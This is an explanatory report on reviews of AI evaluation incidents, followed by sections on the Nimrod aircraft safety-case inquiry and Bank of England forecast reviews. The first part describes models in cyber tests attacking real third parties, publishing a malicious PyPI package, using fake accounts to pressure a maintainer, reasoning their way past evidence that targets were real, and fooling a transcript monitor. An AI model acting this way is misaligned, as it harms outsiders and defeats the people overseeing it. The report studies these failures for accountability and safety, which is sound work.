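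All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule, so it searched for others and broke into a stranger's system.

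The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, which had not yet begun. Its first search had missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

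Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Finding all four again is modest evidence that the scan works. A scan that missed half of such cases would catch all four only 6% of the time, but one that missed a fifth would do so 41% of the time.

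### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). By September it thought the models were at fault too:

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why the models attacked real systems | They believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise | They read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and were reckless |
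| Mythos 5 | Suspected it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it | Had strong evidence that the internet was real, and went on regardless |
| Research model | Stopped once it saw that its target was real, which was grounds for cautious optimism | Rarely stopped when staff replayed the same moment |
| Opus 4.7 | Carried on after recognizing a real system | Same, but because it assumed it had permission |

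The July account relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now says it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. It changed its mind after testing whether those statements were closely related to the models' behavior.

In one test, staff separately showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident. The copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could evidently recognize the evidence but had not done so while pursuing the task.

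In other tests, staff used resampling, in which they edit what a model has seen, restart it from a chosen point in the transcript, and count how often it does the same thing again. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%.

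Only blunter messages worked. Telling the model that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated registry instead. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

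The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be largely luck. When staff replayed up to ten actions from the moment it recognized a real company, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have taken roughly 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might never have stopped.

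Opus 4.7 behaved differently. Its rate of acting against the real company fell only from 69% to 67% when staff added a record showing that the business had existed for years, but it fell to 23% when they added a banner forbidding access, and to zero when the instructions forbade it. Anthropic had suggested in the July report that a prompt listing the permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents, and for Opus 4.7 this looks right. For Mythos 5, a single instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours might not have been enough.

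### Whether a model's account reveals its motive

A model might write "this is a simulation" because it has made an honest mistake, because its reasoning is biased towards whatever lets it finish the task, or because it is pretending to believe this. The sentence is the same in each case, so reviewers need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, better evidence should have changed its behaviour. Such evidence changed what the model wrote much more than what it did, which counts heavily against this explanation. It is harder to test whether the model was only pretending to believe that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's output indicated that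 the surroundings were real. But such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Biased reasoning is therefore the best-supported explanation, although it describes the pattern in the model's conclusions better than it explains its cause.

Asking the model directly gave inconclusive results. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the reply as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of harm and staff asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

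The same problem affects automated monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, another Claude model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same explanation in July. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, since the monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote down the harm it had done. A reviewer would do better to read the actions first without the explanations, and then read both together.

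### AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

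Both AISI and Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, but only AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, to see what a capable attacker could do. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt cannot be the whole cause, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

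AISI's security team stopped everything within an hour of noticing the activity, which had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came when an agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, so an agent that had kept to ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. The activity began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. OpenAI's disclosure evidently did not lead AISI to suspend its tests.

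AISI was more careful about motive than Anthropic had been five days earlier. It wrote that the evidence was mixed and that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI therefore had no claim about the model's beliefs to withdraw when it published its study of causes in October.

### Replaying the attack

For that study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, had the model continue from an edited summary of its earlier work. Agent software creates such summaries during long tasks, to replace transcripts that have grown too long. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed language that wrongly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 notes stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and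 that the model was on the real internet. Another AI system invented the responses to the model's commands so that nothing reached the outside world.

With about four notes, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 notes, it kept attacking in all 25 replays, which puts its true attack rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 replays.

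Telling the model about the victim made no measurable difference, but an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks. In Anthropic's PyPI experiments, however, a single line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original attack without any prohibition. Even the explicit prohibition is not a dependable safeguard, because three failures in 25 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 31%.

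These replays all began with an attack under way, so the model may have persisted partly because it had already started. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 invented scenarios in which the model had tried and failed at the challenge but had not yet begun attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs.

The team also examined the model's reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that a proper exercise would never authorize an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

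Every invalid argument the team found favoured carrying on, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The team concludes that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". The one-sidedness supports this, though bad arguments for the true conclusion may be harder to recognize. The team also compared what models said with what they did, and the result depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked while saying that this would harm real people, but when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three.

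### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It also counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgment is harsher than anything in the July report. It rests mainly on what the model did to the maintainer, which is easier to establish than what the model believed.

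The two organizations shared transcripts and findings while they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. They did build separate simulations, however, and Anthropic had published results from its own in September:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
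| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how often any of this would happen in ordinary use. But in both sets of tests, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the models that followed it.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models improved. Anthropic gives more credit to better training, while AISI suspects that the newer models may recognize when someone is testing their alignment. In 2% of runs of AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude only that they cannot rule out this awareness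 as the explanation for the improvement.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment that only it could run. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued the training with more exercises that reward a model for accepting failure instead of breaking a rule. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is a cleaner comparison than one between different models. But the scores came from simulated tests, so the added training may have improved them partly by making the model better at spotting tests. Checking this would require tests that the newer models cannot tell from real work, which neither organization has yet managed to build.

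### What insiders found and what they left out

That experiment led Anthropic to conclude that it had been a mistake to remove the exercises from Mythos 5's training. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with early forms of the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An outsider could not have discovered this from the transcripts of the incidents alone. AISI's researchers also suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks, but said their evidence was indirect because they lacked information about the training.

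Both reviews cover people's other decisions in much less detail. Anthropic's July report attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but neither of its reports explains who misunderstood what, or why, between the January incident and late July, nobody tested the connection. AISI writes that it had earlier considered open internet access an acceptable risk, but doesn't say who decided this or when they last reviewed the decision. Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", which encourages staff to be frank by not punishing them for errors. That is a good reason not to name individuals, but a review can describe a decision and the information behind it without blaming anyone.

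Self-interest may also have affected the first explanation. The July report compared Anthropic's incidents favourably with OpenAI's on four points. Two of these were that the failure was mainly operational and that the newest model had stopped by itself, and the September experiments undermined both. Anthropic attributes the error to its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible, since it published within a week of finding the incidents. But it could have published just as quickly while leaving open what the models had believed, as AISI's report did.

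METR's investigation could cover these omissions. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI's agreement with METR had excluded most questions about staff conduct. The Anthropic agreement has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary. Eight weeks after the 9 September announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published findings by early December. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

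### What changed after July

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports further cases of Claude acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Its September scan had ruled out only other cases as severe as the first four, so the two reports are consistent, but a reader of the earlier report could easily have thought the search was over.

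Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times report on one of these cases. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The false police tip shows the limits of Anthropic's July search, which covered only cybersecurity tests and so would have missed an incident that required no hacking. It doesn't show that the July fixes failed, because Anthropic announced them only on 30 July. The delay is harder to excuse, because the tip remained undetected or unreported for weeks after Anthropic promised that day to expand its monitoring of test transcripts.

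In July, Anthropic treated the problem as one of tests that should have been sealed off but were not. AISI's report of 4 August showed that a model could do the same damage through a connection its testers had opened deliberately. AISI responded by requiring a specific justification for internet access in each case, and Anthropic confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic imposed a comparable restriction more than two months after AISI's report, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations with its own October report. Some of those evaluations must therefore still have had access until then.

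## The Nimrod Review: a public inquiry into a failed aircraft safety case

Anthropic and AISI wrote little about who had approved the tests that went wrong, or why. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, focuses on such decisions. It examines a safety case for a military aircraft that exploded in flight, explains how the safety case's authors missed the danger, and criticizes ten individuals.

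The aircraft, XV230, was a Nimrod reconnaissance plane that had entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

The manufacturers created the danger in three stages. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in a compartment that also held fuel pipes. Its successor, British Aerospace, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Review's executive summary, concluded that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct.

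If so, every part may have worked as designed. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, says it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed. The valve was meant to release fuel and the duct to be hot. An investigator looking only for a broken component might have found nothing to fix.

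### How the safety case missed the fire

New regulations in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005. It cost several hundred thousand pounds, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

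Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the fleet had flown without the permanent refuelling equipment for about the first 20 of those years, and from the late 1990s the RAF used it much more heavily. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

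The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that did not match the aircraft:

| Safety case | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting | It operated routinely throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some was in poor condition |
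| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the last estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million annual flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. If it was for each coupling, the gap between the estimate and the actual leak rate is smaller, but the regulator still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

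These errors are the best answer to the objection that Haddon-Cave was relying on hindsight when he said he believed a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. An engineer could have disproved the first three statements in 2004 by inspecting an aircraft or asking someone who flew it, and the fourth by checking the maintenance records. The people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

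BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, H73 was still "open" (not resolved) and "unclassified" (not rated for seriousness). The Review puts the share of hazards left open at 40% and the share left unclassified at 30%, while the regulator's manual gives 40% and "over 30%". These figures can't simply be added, because H73 was in both groups, so the share of hazards with at least one of the two problems was between 40% and roughly 70%.

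BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team could have learned the number by reading the reports carefully, but instead signed off the work in what Haddon-Cave later described as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

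QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was supposed to catch such mistakes. It never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. Although it was a separate company, it had not formed its own opinion of the work.

### The Review's terms and powers

Des Browne, then Defence Secretary, announced the Review on 4 December 2007. The terms of reference, which *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* reproduces, required Haddon-Cave to examine how the ministry had assured the Nimrod's safety from 1979 until the accident, including the safety case, and "to assess where responsibility lies for any failures".

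The Review lacked the statutory powers of a public inquiry, such as compelling witnesses to give evidence, though people often call it one. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, adds that it sat in the ministry's premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, but he thinks its conclusions and its naming of "the incompetent" leave no doubt about its independence. These are good evidence that Haddon-Cave did not protect his hosts, but they can't show whether he received everything he needed, since he depended on people's willingness to cooperate. He also had help from outside the ministry, including from NASA and Britain's civil aviation and workplace safety regulators.

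The Review could also build on the work of an RAF board of inquiry, which had spent seven months on the physical causes. The board had little wreckage to study because enemy forces had cut short the work at the crash site, but British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions. Haddon-Cave relied on the board's findings and could therefore spend most of his effort on why nobody had prevented the fire. He changed one significant detail after new evidence persuaded him that an overflow was a more probable source than a leaking coupling. The board had thought the two equally likely.

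Haddon-Cave was much less impressed by the coroner's inquest. The coroner had recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete, and had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave thought the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of the legal test, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". He called the accusation unjustified because the fundamental problems were "structure, culture, and procedure, not indifference". This fits awkwardly with his own description of the safety case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", though the coroner was describing the whole ministry.

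The Nimrod fleet kept flying throughout the review. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference required him to issue an interim report immediately if he found anything that threatened the fleet's safety, and he never thought this necessary.

### Naming the people responsible

The ten people he singled out were three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team, two QinetiQ employees and two successive heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the ministry that supported equipment in service. His test for criticizing someone, quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, was whether they had fallen below standards reasonably expected "at the time, given their rank, roles and responsibilities". He also required that naming them be necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest. The words "at the time" matter most, because they meant judging people by what they could have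 known before the fire.

He included the two logistics chiefs because of the organizational pressures on the project team. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the ministry told its logistics organization to cut costs by 20% in about five years, reorganized it repeatedly and abolished the post of RAF chief engineer. In 1998 an internal review had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. It was dismissed in the notes of a meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures were a significant cause of the loss. His conclusion is plausible but harder to check than the errors about the duct, since nobody can know how carefully a team under less pressure would have read the reports.

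George Baber, the project team's leader, told the Review that at times his superiors had not supervised him enough, and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of safety management above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained Baber's failures but did not think it excused them. According to Army Technology, Baber testified that his team had rated an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and should have rated it higher. He mainly blamed a "fundamental design flaw".

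In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the Review, BAE Systems apologized "unreservedly" for failings in how it had applied its internal processes and procedures. That is a milder fault than deliberately failing to tell a customer about unresolved hazards. The Ministry of Defence also apologized and promised a full response after studying the Review.

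Naming people makes it harder for an organization to apologize in general terms while nobody answers for a particular decision. The project team had delegated the safety case to a relatively junior person. Haddon-Cave also kept the blame from settling on that person by naming their superiors and the officers who ran the organization above them.

If a review names individuals, witnesses who fear being named may say less. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its "blameless" review, and Haddon-Cave recommended a culture in which staff report problems freely. His executive summary identifies all ten people only by their jobs, and a reader can still follow the causes of the accident. The names therefore help hold people accountable but add little to the explanation of the accident, so a reviewer who mainly wants candid evidence could leave them out.

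### What the Review recommended

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* counts 90 recommendations in the review. Those about safety cases address problems that Haddon-Cave found across the armed forces. Consultants wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process without asking whether the argument was right. People could access the complete Nimrod safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

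Few of these complaints were new. In about 2001, when BAE Systems was just starting on the Nimrod safety case, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote too many of them, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017, but to change them in several ways:

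- The armed forces and their regulator would write them and stop outsourcing them to industry.
- The people who flew and maintained an aircraft would have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft would have a single concise document, owned by the regulator and backed by one register of risks.
- The documents would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".
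- Their name would change to "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

The new name was meant to make authors list an aircraft's risks and think about how it might catch fire, because someone who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe looks for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave took up a similar suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled".

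### Whether practice changed

The most visible reform was the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates every aircraft on the British military register. Haddon-Cave had recommended an independent airworthiness authority. There was an early sign of closer checking in September 2010, when ministry staff were validating BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod's planned replacement, the MRA4. According to a restricted summary later quoted in the press, they found an uninsulated section of hot-air pipe in an area that also contained fuel pipes. This was the same hazard as in the earlier Nimrod, but this time the customer found it before an accident.

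The safety cases themselves improved more slowly. The Military Aviation Authority reports that its audits found people still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. Too often a safety case was a collection of evidence with no argument connecting it, and the teams that bought and supported equipment often ran the process. The Authority commissioned research, received the findings in October 2016, seven years after the Review, and accepted them. It revised its rules to require an argument that covers both an aircraft's equipment and how the armed forces operate it, and that the armed forces maintain throughout the aircraft's life.

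Two of Haddon-Cave's recommendations took a different form in the regulator's manual. He had wanted the regulator to own the safety case, but the manual makes the operator responsible for it. This is arguably an improvement, because a regulator that owns a safety case is badly placed to challenge it. The manual also keeps the name "safety case" and defines one as a case that the aircraft "is safe for a given application", which retains the emphasis he had tried to remove. But it spends several pages on the errors in the Nimrod safety case, so people writing new ones can at least learn what went wrong.

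Within a few years, anyone could confirm that the ministry had set up a regulator, but it took audits to find that many safety cases were still poor. Outsiders know this because the new regulator described the problem in its own manual.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks bad practice is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which discusses Nimrod at length, she wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. In a reply with the same title, Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. He also thinks she relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed model of a safety case. Wilkinson has a stake in the matter, since he helped develop the British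 offshore system and was the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator, but his objection to the missing source is fair.

Leveson (2014) made a more careful case in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article. She noted that civil aviation had among the best accident records and relied on prescriptive rules, which tell companies what to do instead of letting them devise their own safety arguments. But she also warned against attributing differences in accident rates between countries to how they regulate safety, and comparisons between industries have the same weakness.

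Her point about resources is stronger. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. An American regulator with so few people could not examine a separate argument for each installation.

Researchers who work on safety cases concede much of this. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They point out that the benefits of most other safety activities are also unproven, and that safety cases should be compared with whatever else engineers could do with the same money and effort.

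The sharpest disagreement is about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and discount the rest. Leveson argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will fall into this bias, and so will the reviewers who read their argument. She says most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. A day later, Leveson (2014) added that a required process avoids the problem because companies do not choose which evidence to submit.

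Another engineer on the list, Ladkin (2014), asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs "don't suffer from it in spades" if the bias is so serious. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a related post, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. Its author reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, but this is one person's experience, and people who share such a bias have trouble noticing it.

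The Nimrod Review supports Leveson's warning about confirmation bias but not her remedy. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a very clear example of that bias. However, the people who wrote the safety case also treated it as a box-ticking exercise, and a team with that attitude could complete a prescribed checklist just as carelessly.

Wilkinson would counter the bias with a strong regulator that challenges every safety case. Appointing a challenger is not enough, because QinetiQ had a similar task as the Nimrod project's adviser and signed off without reading BAE Systems' reports. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument wrote counter-cases, and QinetiQ could hardly have written one about the Nimrod without reading those reports.

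## Central bank reviews: the Bank of England's forecasts and the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank

Haddon-Cave could show that the Nimrod's safety case was wrong by comparing it with the aircraft. It is harder to show that an economic forecast was badly made, because even a sound forecast will miss if a war or a pandemic intervenes. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts that peak more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. The Bank's board of directors, the Court, asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve (the "Fed"), to review how the Bank makes and uses its forecasts. By contrast, when Silicon Valley Bank, which the Fed supervised, collapsed in March 2023, one of the Fed's own most senior officials led the review and published it within seven weeks.

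### How large the errors were

Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank with other forecasters. His measure was the root mean square error: square each miss, average the squares and take the square root. The result is in percentage points and gives extra weight to large misses. For inflation forecasts made a year ahead, he found:

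| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

The Bank's typical forecast error grew about sevenfold between the first period and the last, yet the Bank still ranked fourth of the six central banks. Outside forecasters of British inflation did no better. Their errors and the Bank's had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean they moved exactly in step.

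A review's verdict can depend on which forecasters it compares the Bank with. For economic growth in 2020 and early 2021, the Bank's error was 12.95 points, while those of four other central banks ranged from 4.44 to 7.23. But outside forecasters of the British economy had an error of 12.85. Britain's output swung especially widely in the pandemic, and a reviewer who compared the Bank only with foreign central banks would have blamed its staff for the effect of those swings.

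Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable". His comparison of the Bank with its peers is strong evidence that it was no worse than they were, but weaker evidence that it was merely unlucky, because forecasters who use similar theories can make the same mistake. Bernanke allowed for this, writing that any faults in method were common to central banks.

Bank staff later compared the forecasts with simple statistical models, which use little economic theory, and found that none would have done better over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. These results make a shared textbook error less likely but don't rule it out, because a model that extrapolates from calm decades would have missed the surge in inflation for a different reason.

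### Separating shocks from mistakes

A second method is to rerun the old forecast with corrected assumptions. The Bank's inflation forecasts are conditional on interest rates and energy prices following the paths that markets expect, and on the government doing what it has announced. Once the true energy prices are known, staff can put them into the old forecast and see how much of the error disappears. Suppose, in round numbers, that the forecast was 3%, the outcome was 11%, and the rerun gives 7%. Energy prices then account for four of the eight points of error, and the rest could be due to other shocks, a bad model or bad judgement.

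Bernanke recommended that the Bank make such calculations systematically, and its staff published one in January 2026. To limit hindsight, they compared the forecasts only with alternatives that used data available at the time. They found that energy prices explained about half of the peak error and other global factors most of the rest. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, argued that it would be strange to call the error a failure, since the markets and everyone else could not see the future either.

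Part of the explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the Bank's 2021 models would have missed some of the effect of world export prices even if staff had known those prices. Taylor's notes on the calculation divide the effect into what the models would have predicted with that knowledge and an "additional impact", which staff estimated afterwards by examining how the prices of different goods had moved. Missing this additional impact is a fault in the models, though perhaps one that nobody could have corrected in time.

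The Bank's record after 2022 gives better evidence of avoidable error. Its medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low, and its staff concluded that outside shocks could not fully explain this. The Bank had also overpredicted unemployment since 2015. Bernanke had called a long run of misses in one direction a particularly strong signal that forecasters should rethink their model. If misses were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, six in a row in the same direction would happen only about 3% of the time. Quarterly forecasts overlap, so a real run of six is less surprising, but errors that last for years are hard to attribute to chance.

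Bernanke proposed using the same evidence to test for groupthink. If unpredictable events caused the errors, groupthink was probably not to blame, but if the errors came from persistent failures to correct models or judgements, the Bank might need to hear more dissent. The 2026 findings give some support to the second possibility.

Other errors came from the Bank's own conventions. In February 2021 it forecast high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme would end, although most people expected ministers to renew it. In August 2022 it assumed that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although most people again expected otherwise. The long recession it forecast in November 2022 never came. It had predicted one largely because its forecast used market expectations of interest rates, which were probably higher than the committee's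 own.

In each case the Bank stated its assumption, much as a safety case states its validity conditions. But Bernanke thought the committee's members almost certainly did not consider these forecasts the most reasonable. Many readers took them for unconditional predictions, and he warned that such episodes could damage trust in the Bank even if it had published every condition.

### What Bernanke found inside the Bank

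The most serious problems Bernanke found were in the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, and staff had to move results between models by hand. Makeshift repairs had accumulated for years. The system took so much effort to run that staff had little time to improve it or to find out why earlier forecasts had gone wrong.

Bernanke said the Bank's central model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. It assumed that people's long-run expectations of inflation stayed at 2%, the Bank's target, so inflation in the model always returned there eventually. It had no detailed account of energy or finance. Staff no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates, a basic part of the forecast, and relied increasingly on other models and their own judgement.

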